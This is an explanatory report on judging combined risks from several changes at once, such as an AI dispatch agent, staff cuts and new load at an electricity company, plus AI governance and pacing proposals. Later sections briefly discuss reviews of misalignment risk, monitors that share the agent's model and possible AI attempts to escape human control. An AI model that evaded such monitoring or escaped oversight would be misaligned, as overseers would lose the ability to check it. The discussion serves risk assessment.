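An auditor could also measure how strongly errors spread. Brummitt and colleagues analysed their sandpiles as a branching process, in which each failure causes some average number of further failures, m. If m is below 1 and stays the same throughout,

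average total failures from one initial failure = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

The company could insert false sensor readings into a test copy of its systems and count the errors that follow. If each error directly causes an average of m = 0.9 more, one false reading leads to ten errors on average, including itself. A check that catches half of the errors before they spread would lower m to 0.45 and the average total to about 1.8. If m is 1 or more, the average total has no limit in this model, although a real system eventually runs out of parts that can fail.

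These tests should include people too. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) proposes that when an organisation reduces workers to passively monitoring an AI system, they become complacent, lose track of the situation and then miss later failures. Trying to fix one problem can also worsen another. For example, detailed explanations of an AI system's advice can overwhelm busy doctors, who then accept the advice without checking it. The paper presents its overall model as a foundation for future empirical research, so an assessor should treat the model as a list of possibilities to check.

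The evidence for these cascades varies a great deal:

| Cascade | Evidence so far | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rising voltage disconnects power plants | Observed in Spain, with records to the second | Protection settings of local plants |
| Loss of communications slows the return of power | Observed in the same blackout | How many hours it would add locally |
| Interdependent networks collapse abruptly | Mathematical analysis and simulation | Which real links have no backup |
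| AI agents form rival echo chambers | Observed in a simulated social network | Whether agents with real tasks do the same |
| Agents spread a false risk label | Scenario | Logs from connected agencies |
| A chatbot turns stress into a formal case | Invented illustration | Error rates at each step |

### One path through the electricity company

By October, all four of the company's changes are in place. The assessor traces what might happen if lightning strikes a major line. (The times and numbers are illustrative.)

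| Time | Failure | How it spreads | Barrier that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | Three voltage dips cause data centres using 500 megawatts to disconnect | The grid has a surplus of power, and the voltage rises | Connection terms that require data centres to stay connected through brief dips |
| 2 minutes | The AI agent, which has no record of such a swing, recommends shutting down a power station | That station has been absorbing reactive power | A fixed rule that blocks such advice while the voltage is high |
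| 3 minutes | An inexperienced operator accepts the advice | The voltage rises further | Approval from a second, experienced operator |
| 4 minutes | Solar farms disconnect one after another, and 400,000 customers lose power | Mobile masts switch to their batteries | Reactors that switch on automatically |
| 4 hours | The masts' batteries run out | The company loses contact with its crews and substations | A separate radio network with 24 hours of backup power |

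The alarm monitor isn't on the list of barriers because it uses the same model as the agent. The barrier at four minutes has to be automatic, since the large disconnections in Spain took about 20 seconds. At the last step, the company has hours to respond, so it can rely on people, provided they aren't all busy elsewhere.

To estimate how often the first four steps would end in a blackout, the assessor multiplies the frequency of the first event by the chance of each later step. Suppose such dips happen twice a year, the agent gives the bad advice 10% of the time, operators accept it 40% of the time, and a cascade follows 25% of the time:

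2 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.02 blackouts a year

That is one every 50 years, and this path alone would use up the board's whole 2% limit. If the operators were experienced and accepted the advice only 10% of the time, it would be one every 200 years. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The agent's average error rate over an ordinary year would be the wrong number to use, because the agent may be much less reliable just after a sudden swing in demand.

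A rule that blocks the bad advice nine times out of ten would reduce the frequency from one blackout in 50 years to one in 500, but only for this path. The radio network would help shorten long blackouts, including those that start in a way the assessor never thought of, but it wouldn't prevent any. The company can test the network by switching off its mobile connection during a drill and having crews restore a section of the grid by radio.

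## Limited capacity to respond, and the order and pace of change

The electricity company may have hours to stop a slow cascade, but it can use them only if its engineers aren't already busy. The assessor first set aside the possibility that the data centre would interact with the intruders or the staff cut, because no technical mechanism seemed to connect them. But changes can interact without a direct link. Here, the data centre and the intruders both create work for the same engineers, and the staff cut leaves fewer engineers to do it.

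### A queue for one response team

Suppose one team of senior engineers investigates every incident that automatic equipment can't handle. The team can resolve m incidents a week, and r arrive. If incidents arrive at random,

mean time to resolve an incident = 1 ÷ (m − r)

including the time an incident spends waiting. With m at 10, an incident that never waits takes a tenth of a week on average, or half a working day. Now suppose that each source of trouble produces three incidents a week, which is 30% of what the team can handle. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

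| Sources of incidents | Capacity in use | Mean time to resolve | Compared with no waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 working days | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 60% | 1.25 working days | 2.5 times |
| 3 | 90% | 5 working days | 10 times |
| 4 | 120% | No limit | The backlog grows by two incidents a week |

One source adds about 40% to the basic handling time, so an assessor who added up the separate effects would predict that three sources make handling take 2.3 times the basic time, rather than 10 times. The delay grows so quickly because random arrivals sometimes bunch together, and a team that is busy 90% of the time rarely gets a quiet spell in which to catch up, while one that is busy 30% of the time soon does.

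This is the simplest model in queueing theory. It assumes that incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary widely, and that the team works on one incident at a time without getting faster or slower. Storms and attackers can cause many incidents at once, which breaks the first assumption and makes delays longer. Delays are shorter when handling times vary less, and if every incident took exactly half a day, the figure for three sources would be 5.5 times instead of 10. The formula gives a long-run average, and at 90% load a team that starts with no backlog would take most of a year to get close to it.

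The company's staff cut creates no incidents in this model but lowers m. If the team loses a third of its capacity, it can resolve about 6.7 incidents a week, and the year looks like this:

| Period | What is new | Incidents a week | Team can resolve | Long-run mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to February | Intrusion attempts | 3 | 10 | 0.7 working days |
| March to May | AI agent | 6 | 10 | 1.25 working days |
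| June to August | Staff cut complete | 6 | 6.7 | 7.5 working days |
| September to December | Data centre | 9 | 6.7 | No limit |

From September the backlog grows by about 2.3 incidents a week, so around 40 more would be waiting by the end of December. An August review could miss the problem, because three months is too short for the summer delay to build up fully.

The team can reduce delays to urgent incidents by dropping all other work when one arrives. Intrusions would then wait only for other intrusions, and would take about 1.4 working days on average even in the autumn. The whole delay would fall on the other incidents. This works only if the team can recognise an urgent incident before investigating it.

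### How often shocks strike the same country together

Governments face a similar problem when a flood and a currency crisis happen in the same year. This is a narrower version of Bales's point about weakened institutions. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Shocks and polycrises* (2025) summarises a study that counted shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019, including extreme weather, economic crises, industrial accidents and armed conflicts. Until 2000, it became more common for several types of shock to hit the same country in the same year. After that, the rate levelled off or fell slightly, with large differences between regions.

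That is evidence against the idea that crises have coincided increasingly often everywhere. It is weak evidence about how much strain governments were under, because the study counts shocks without weighing their severity. Two shocks in one year may also be months apart, and changes in how thoroughly countries report disasters could explain part of both trends.

Some shocks coincide by chance. If floods hit a country in 20% of years and banking crises in 5%, and the two are unrelated, both will happen in 1% of years. If each becomes twice as common, both will happen in 4%. Coincidences can therefore increase faster than the shocks do, and emergency workers have to deal with them whether or not one shock caused the other.

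### Recovery time, order and spacing

In 1998, the ecologists Robert Paine, Mia Tegner and Edward Johnson argued that natural communities usually recover from even very large disturbances, such as fires and storms, but that more serious change tends to follow when another disturbance strikes before a community has recovered. They described six cases in which a community seemed to have entered a new long-term state after several disturbances at once or in quick succession. Case histories like these can show that such changes are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how often the changes occur.

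The company also needs time to recover from each change. Suppose the team can resolve 10 incidents a week, five arrive each week, and learning a new system takes up 30% of the team's capacity for six weeks. If two systems arrive six weeks apart, the team can always resolve at least seven incidents a week. If both arrive together, it can resolve only four, and the backlog grows by one a week. The team would clear that backlog soon after the six weeks ended, so the main danger is an emergency during them.

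Order matters when one change removes something that would have helped with the next. If the agent arrives before the experienced operators leave, they can learn its typical mistakes and write them down for their successors. If the operators leave first, the remaining staff will have to discover those mistakes themselves, even though the company ends up with the same agent and the same number of operators either way.

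The length of exposure can change the type of interaction. King, van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), in *Interactions among multiple stressors vary with exposure duration and biological response*, exposed a marine alga to a herbicide and dim light for 72 hours. They measured its photosynthetic efficiency and growth, and compared the results with a multiplicative null model. After 24 hours, the combined effect on photosynthesis was smaller than predicted in most treatments. This antagonism had weakened by 48 hours. But in the dimmest light and at the two highest herbicide doses, the combined effect on growth was much larger than predicted at 48 and 72 hours.

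King and colleagues suggest that the alga responds to dim light by photosynthesising more efficiently, which offsets the herbicide until the alga can't keep it up. They did not test this explanation directly, and they applied both stressors together, so the experiment shows that duration matters, but not whether order does. People also compensate for a while. A team may handle two changes well in the first month by working overtime, and an assessor who measured only that month would conclude that the changes don't interact.

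### When the change is too fast

Some systems can survive a large change if it happens slowly but fail if the same change happens quickly. Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues call this kind of failure a rate-induced transition in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023). They contrast it with a threshold, a level of outside pressure at which the system's stable state disappears however slowly the pressure rises.

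Suppose the company rewrites 60% of its control-room procedures. Each week, operators master a tenth of the procedures that are still unfamiliar. They cope as long as no more than 20% of all procedures are unfamiliar, but beyond that they spend all their time correcting mistakes and stop learning. If the company changes v percentage points a week and operators learn at rate k, then

share still unfamiliar after t weeks = (v ÷ k) × (1 − e^(−kt))

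This share rises towards v ÷ k, so the fastest safe pace is k × 20, or two points a week. At that pace, the rewrite takes 30 weeks and the unfamiliar share peaks at 19%. At six points a week, the rewrite takes ten weeks, but the operators pass their limit just after week four. By the end, about 56% of the procedures are unfamiliar, and in this model that share never falls.

There is less evidence from outside models. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite modelling studies in which corals can adapt to slow warming but decline under rapid warming. They also describe forests in which trees die because droughts intensify faster than hardier species can move in, but note that nobody has explicitly tested forests for rate-induced transitions. They suggest Brexit and financial crashes as further examples, but nobody can rerun those events more slowly to check whether pace was the cause.

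In one model of connected systems, the parts with few connections fail first because they have fewer neighbours to help them adapt. The well-connected parts fail later, after losing neighbours that helped them. A power company that relies on nearby companies for spare crews should also ask how quickly those companies are changing.

Slowing the pace of change helps a team cope with the temporary effort of learning, but not with a permanent increase in work. If the data centre will always produce three incidents a week and the team can handle one, opening it six months later only postpones the backlog, unless the company uses those months to add capacity.

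### The PHP emergency fixes of October 2026

PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, shows what can happen when AI speeds up finding security flaws more than fixing them. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw whose first signs appeared in 2024. Developers suspected that someone could exploit it but found no practical way to do so, and problems with clearer effects took priority. Every proposed fix also had a drawback, such as breaking existing software, and the security team, which made decisions by consensus, could not agree on a fix. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif, whose researchers used AI, reported an attack that worked. OpenAI independently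 reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix became the top priority but still took 71 days.

Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that AI tools have made security reports much easier to write. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports because they were duplicates, did not describe a vulnerability or did not reproduce. The team dismissed about seven reports for each vulnerability it published, and it still had a backlog. Ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real flaw.

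The queue model explains only part of the delay, which the PHP Foundation blames on both a lack of resources and the way the team made decisions. More engineers could have shortened the queue, but they might still have disagreed about which drawback to accept.

Word of the flaws leaked shortly before the planned release, so the team released the fixes a day early. One developer submitted them at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep (PHP Architect, *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22*, 2026). The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on October 17, four days before the fixes (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026).

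Nobody had reported mass hacking by late October, though many people had expected it. The security firm GreyNoise's tracker, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), had recorded 209,276 attempts by October 28 but only two successes, both against the firm's own vulnerable sensors. The next day, Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, put GreyNoise's count of successes at six or more and reported another firm's allegation that a Chinese group had breached servers affiliated with the US government. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives two reasons why a wave of hacks did not follow: most of those who knew about the flaws kept them secret until the release, and the flaws were, by luck, hard to exploit.

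On November 19, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Arghire reported the same day that another flaw had been public for almost four weeks before its fix was ready (*PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). On December 3, Irei was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

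The lack of a disaster doesn't settle that question, because the emergency work may have prevented one. That work was also disruptive. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Japanese banks also went offline, although officials in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands knew of no successful attack at that point.

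Users also have to install a fix after it is released. Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the patch. Even if the electricity company learns of a flaw on the day its supplier releases a fix, it could remain vulnerable if nobody is free to install the update.

Rushing repairs can create more work. If the company's engineers have to redo one repair in ten, nine new incidents a week require ten repairs, which is the full team's capacity. The backlog then grows without limit, even though fewer new incidents arrive each week than the team can repair.

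### How capacity can grow

The PHP Foundation had started to add capacity before the emergency. It created a second security team in May, then hired one developer in July to sort and fix reported problems and another in September to make the software more robust. The original team has begun to change its process so that a majority can decide. It also postpones less urgent work, and it left a third related flaw for a routine release because an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

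AI also helps people respond to security reports. Daubois describes using an OpenAI security tool to check whether reported attacks work and to group reports that have the same cause. The tool shortens the work on each report, but skilled people still have to make every decision and write or review every patch.

When a team is almost overloaded, even a modest gain in capacity helps a lot. If the electricity company's full team faces nine incidents a week and AI raises its capacity from 10 to 12, the mean time to resolve an incident falls from a week to a third of a week. But AI can also add incidents by helping attackers and producing false alarms. If incidents rise by 20% as well, the mean time falls only to 0.83 weeks. If they rise by 40%, the team can't keep up. Proposals to slow AI releases would limit the growth in incidents rather than raise the team's capacity.

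Extra capacity may not be available when the company needs it most. Experienced operators have to spend time training new ones, which reduces capacity at first. An AI tool that sorts incidents could fail at the same time as the dispatch agent if both run on the same model.

### How an assessor would measure it

The company should record when each incident arrives, when someone starts work on it, when they finish, and how many hours of skilled work it takes. A count of resolved incidents, such as PHP's 121 published or closed reports, doesn't show how many arrived or how close the team was to its limit.

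The assessor should also calculate the load for each scarce skill separately. A team of twenty may be busy only half the time while its two members who understand the grid's protection settings are busy 95% of the time. The PHP team had this problem because only a few of its developers knew the language's internal engine well enough to work on the fix.

A short record leaves the incident rate uncertain. If 108 incidents arrive in twelve weeks, the average is nine a week, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7.3 to 10.7. If the team can handle 10 a week, the long-run mean time from an incident's arrival to its resolution could be about two working days, or it could grow without limit. The assessor should therefore report the range, and treat a team that seems to be at 90% of capacity as possibly overloaded already.

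The company can use drills to get information that its records lack. It could stage a false intrusion and a line fault on separate days, then stage both together and compare the repair times. It should repeat the drill a few months after each change, once the initial overtime has ended. The company can estimate its recovery time by counting the weeks until repair times return to their earlier level.

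## Turning a joint assessment into a decision

The electricity company's board doesn't have to accept or reject its changes as a package. It can allow them all, drop one, stagger them, add a safeguard or wait for more evidence. Each option calls for different estimates:

| Option | What the assessor has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | The total risk with every change in place, and how uncertain it is |
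| Drop one change | The total risk with every change except that one |
| Stagger the changes | The risk in each period, and how long staff take to recover from each change |
| Add a safeguard | How much risk it removes while the other changes are in place |
| Wait for evidence | The chance that the evidence would change the decision, and the cost of waiting |

Suppose the assessor adds the attackers and the data centre to the earlier estimates for the agent and the staff cut. The result might look like this (the figures, like all the company's, are illustrative):

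| Situation from September | Yearly chance of a serious blackout |
|---|---|
| All four changes as planned | 9% |
| No agent | 4% |
| No staff cut | 4% |
| No agent and no staff cut | 2.5% |
| Neither, and the data centre stays connected through brief voltage dips | 1.7% |

The board tolerates a risk of 2%. Dropping both of its own projects would still leave the risk above that limit, so the board also needs better terms with the data centre.

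Staggering can make a bad plan look acceptable. Suppose the yearly rate is 1.5% in January and February, 3% from March, 7.5% from June and 9% from September. The chance of a blackout during the year is then about

(2 × 1.5% + 3 × 3% + 3 × 7.5% + 4 × 9%) ÷ 12 = 5.9%

If the company postpones the agent and the staff cut until December, the total for the year falls to about 2.4%, but the next year still starts at a rate of 9%. The board therefore needs to see both the total for the year and the rate at the end of the schedule.

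### Which change to remove

The benefit of removing a change depends on what else stays:

benefit of removal = risk with every change − risk with every change except this one

Removing the agent lowers the risk by five percentage points, although adding the agent raises it by only one when that is the only change. Keeping the operators also lowers the risk by five points. Doing both lowers it by 6.5 points, not ten, because either step alone removes the interaction between adding the agent and losing the operators.

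Removing one change can bring less benefit than expected when it interacts antagonistically with another. In *Managing for Interactions between Local and Global Stressors of Ecosystems* (2013), Brown, Saunders and colleagues modeled seagrass and fish communities whose managers could limit a local stressor, such as overfishing, but couldn't stop climate change. Reducing the local stressor brought larger gains when the two stressors were synergistic, but did little or even made the ecosystem worse when they were antagonistic. They concluded that in antagonistic cases, local action helps most in places that climate change affects least.

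Something similar could happen in a control room, where a noisy alarm system distracts a fresh crew but may keep a tired one awake. If operators mishandle 10% of disturbances with the noise alone, 15% with tiredness alone and 12% with both, switching off the alarm raises a tired crew's error rate from 12% to 15%. An assessor who looked only at the separate effects would recommend switching it off.

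### Limits that leave room for combinations

A regulator can't study every combination, so it might set each individual limit low enough that most combinations stay safe. Chemical regulators have debated this for years, partly because of an experiment by Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), *Something from "Nothing"*. They tested eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, using yeast modified to respond to it. The mixture had a clear effect even though each chemical was below its no-effect level, the highest concentration at which it had no detectable effect alone.

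Concentration addition, which adds up the doses before working out the effect, predicted the result well, so this was not synergy. Adding the separate effects gave far too low a figure. If eight chemicals act in the same way and each is at half its no-effect level, together they amount to four times the no-effect level of one.

The European Union has considered a mixture assessment factor to deal with this. If Eᵢ is people's exposure to chemical i and Sᵢ is the level considered safe for that chemical alone, a common rule for a mixture is

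E₁/S₁ + E₂/S₂ + … + Eₙ/Sₙ ≤ 1

When all n chemicals are at their individual limits, the sum is n. The factor, F, lowers each limit to Sᵢ/F, so the sum can't exceed n/F. Setting F to n would guarantee that the mixture passes. Proposed values have been smaller, such as 5 or 10, because a few chemicals usually account for most of the risk in a real mixture.

In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission promised to assess how to add such a factor to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. It then repeatedly postponed revising REACH and had still not published a proposal at the end of 2025. Industry groups object that a general factor would restrict many chemicals that contribute almost nothing to any harmful mixture, and they want regulators to target the few that do. Supporters answer that regulators rarely know which chemicals people will encounter together. A fixed factor can also be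 too small for a heavily polluted place, and it does not guarantee protection against strong synergy.

For AI, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends adequate margins of safety and says developers should test how capabilities interact and how models interact. Such a margin is hard to express as a number, because a threshold such as "significantly helps people with basic technical training make a weapon" can't be divided by ten the way a regulator can divide a concentration.

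To decide when to strengthen its safeguards, a developer would need a test score that rises with the danger, evidence about the score at which serious harm becomes likely, and an estimate of how much users could add to the model's abilities with other models and tools. Suppose serious harm becomes likely at a score of 60. The developer might subtract ten points because testers can miss some of a model's ability, and another ten for what users could add. It would then strengthen its safeguards at 40. If new models gain five points a month, scores would take four months to rise from 40 to 60, or two months if the pace doubled.

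The score of 60 would be uncertain. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. They favour thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety.

A margin is easier to set for risk than for capability. The electricity company could divide its 2% limit by four and allow each change to add half a percentage point. All four original changes would fail, since each carried a 1% risk. This protects against small risks adding up, but two changes that each add 0.4 points alone would pass even if together they added five points. The company should therefore use a joint estimate for the combinations it has studied and keep the margin for the rest.

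### Approvals that lapse

An approval can become wrong even if the people who gave it made no mistake. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training were strong. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

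A conclusion that relies on models having limited capabilities no longer applies once a model is capable enough, even if safeguards and training stay the same. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

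Reviews also take time. The Risk Report covered Anthropic's models up to July 15, and the October review appeared 97 days later. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. That seems right, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. But a periodic assessment still needs a rule for what happens between reviews.

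An earlier Anthropic report included part of such a rule. Its claims covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and future models only within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An approval should similarly name the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of them fails.

An approval also needs an end date, because one of its conditions can fail without anyone noticing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. If so, an approval that lasts until someone detects a problem may last too long.

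The electricity company could approve its agent until December 31, provided that each shift has enough experienced operators, the provider doesn't change the model, and the agent gets no new tools. If a manager cut staff so that a shift had too few experienced operators, the approval would lapse automatically and the board would have to consider the staffing cut and the agent together.

### A limit for a whole sector

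Bank regulators check the safety of each bank, and they also watch for risks that build up across all banks at once. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposed in July to do the same for the AI models that developers use internally. The proposal borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis and require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Its main measure is

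effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is the computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical model with C = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15. The product is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. A developer that withholds information therefore faces tighter controls.

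The hypothetical developer has also tested too little. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but only 588 count after a discount for testers who lacked independence or full access. The strictest tier requires 1,000. The developer must disconnect the model from production software and can't extend the model's use until independent evaluators have examined it. Across the sector, requirements would tighten when capabilities rise unusually fast. A coordinator would also look for signs of shared weakness, such as one trick that defeats two developers' safeguards.

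Mehta calls the tiers and the testing weights illustrative, and nobody has calibrated them. Small differences in judgment can change the result. If the upper value for autonomy were 0.65 instead of 0.85, the invented model would score 4.9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the strictest tier.

A more basic problem is that the formula measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. If every model's reach doubles, R stays the same and the measure shows no increase. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate, but it repeats the weakness of a moving baseline. Using a fixed reference year would avoid this weakness.

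Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work there. For example, regulators can audit a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent for a model's capability. Mehta therefore proposes treating the scores as measurements that pilot exercises would calibrate and could prove wrong. That is a good reason to run a pilot, but until it succeeds, a low score shouldn't count as permission to deploy anything.

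### A wait between model generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes a sector-wide rule that needs less measurement. A developer that builds a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial", and the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

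A wait matters most when AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build one model, and each model halves the time needed for the next:

| Wait between models | Time to build four models |
|---|---|
| None | 120 + 60 + 30 + 15 = 225 days |
| 14 days | 267 days |
| 90 days | 495 days |

A developer can't complete a generation in less time than the wait, however short the work becomes. The table exaggerates the effect because it is calculated as if all work stops during the wait, whereas people and older models could carry on. A developer might also avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger".

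Even a 90-day wait would do little to help the electricity company. The wait applies to a developer's research, and the company may need a year to approve a new model. The company would benefit only indirectly, if stronger models reached attackers more slowly.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development by asking whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the technical problem is harder than Amodei assumes, waiting gives researchers more time but does not itself solve it.

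Voluntary limits are also easy to withdraw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a critic's complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when thresholds are crude, but other companies can't plan around a company's stop rule if that company may rewrite it.

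### A staged decision for the electricity company

The board decides to keep its experienced posts filled this year, by persuading some operators to retire later while they train successors. It introduces the other changes in stages:

| Period | What the company allows | Evidence needed to continue | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May | The agent advises silently, and operators don't see the advice | No dangerous advice in 3,000 recorded situations | Any dangerous advice means a new trial |
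| June to August | Operators see the advice. A fixed rule blocks dangerous shutdowns, and a simple alarm runs without AI | Crews mishandle no more disturbances than before | Too many mishandled disturbances two weeks in a row |
| September to December | The data centre connects 100 megawatts at a time and must stay connected through brief dips | The response team uses no more than 80% of its capacity | Any disconnection during a routine dip |
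| Next year | The company leaves one post empty at a time | Crews repeat the joint drills successfully | Repair times rise |

With these safeguards, the assessor estimates a yearly risk of 1.9% once the whole data centre is connected. That is within the limit, but the margin is smaller than the likely error in the estimate, so the company can't rely on the estimate without the checks.

Before September, intrusions and the agent produce six incidents a week for a team that can resolve ten. If each 100 megawatts adds one more, the team's load rises to 70%, 80% and then 90%. Under the capacity rule, the last 100 megawatts will have to wait until the company trains more engineers or finds a way to reduce incidents. The company must write this condition into the connection agreement before the data centre opens, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

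Blackouts are too rare to serve as the stop signal. Even at a yearly risk of 9%, the company would have about a 97% chance of getting through four months without one. It needs signals that change sooner, such as mishandled disturbances, repair times and the share of bad recommendations that operators catch.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a weekly check has a 5% chance of signalling a problem when nothing is wrong. Over 17 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. If the company stops only after alarms in two consecutive weeks, the chance of stopping needlessly is about 4%. But if a real problem shows up in 60% of weekly checks, the average time to stop rises from 1.7 weeks to 4.4. The two-week rule suits gradual changes in performance. One piece of dangerous advice can black out a city, so for that risk the company should stop at the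 first alarm and accept more false ones.

A stop rule also has to specify who can switch off the agent at any hour, and the crew has to be able to work without it. The company could run one shift a week with the agent off, so that operators keep their skills and switching it off doesn't create a new emergency.

Delay costs money too. If the agent would save $4 million a year and the staff cut $3 million, postponing the agent by five months and the staff cut by a year costs about $4.7 million. The staged plan lowers the year's blackout risk from 5.9% to about 1.7%. If a blackout costs $500 million, that reduction is worth about $21 million, before subtracting the cost of the safeguards. A reduction of just under one percentage point would cover the cost of the delay alone, so the board doesn't need precise estimates to choose the staged plan.

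The calculation would change if the agent made the grid safer. If it lowered the yearly blackout rate by half a percentage point, for example, keeping its advice hidden for five months would add about 0.2 points to the year's risk. If the silent trial starts to show such a benefit, the board should shorten it.

### Who can decide for several organisations

The company may not choose the safest plan on its own, because its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. If the company would pay only $50 million of a blackout's $500 million cost, the staged plan is worth about $2.1 million to it but costs $4.7 million. An energy regulator that counts customers' losses would find from the same estimates that the plan is worth its cost.

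No single organisation controls all four changes, but several can each deal with part of the problem. The company can require its AI provider to give notice before replacing the model and to keep the old version available. The grid operator or regulator can set connection rules for every data centre, so that the technology company can't take its project to a less careful neighbour. Nobody can negotiate with the attackers, so the plan has to leave spare capacity to handle their attacks.

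A joint decision is harder among AI developers. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the signatories asked all frontier laboratories to negotiate a shared pacing framework that third parties could verify. They saw this as adding to government action, not replacing it. In June, Amodei had proposed that the government require tests and be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government can bind a developer that refuses to join a voluntary agreement, but it needs people who can judge the evidence.

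Those people and methods are mostly missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on overriding other laws than on the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Mehta suggests that two US agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, share the coordinator's job, but notes that neither has the authority to require reports or enforce rules, so the system would start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta also warns that a government could misuse the coordinator, and proposes limits on data use, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

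Most of the reports in Mehta's system would come from developers and the people who test their models. A coordinator for joint transitions would also need reports from the organisations that use AI. Otherwise it could learn that a model had become more capable without learning that a power company was about to lose the operators who check that model's advice.
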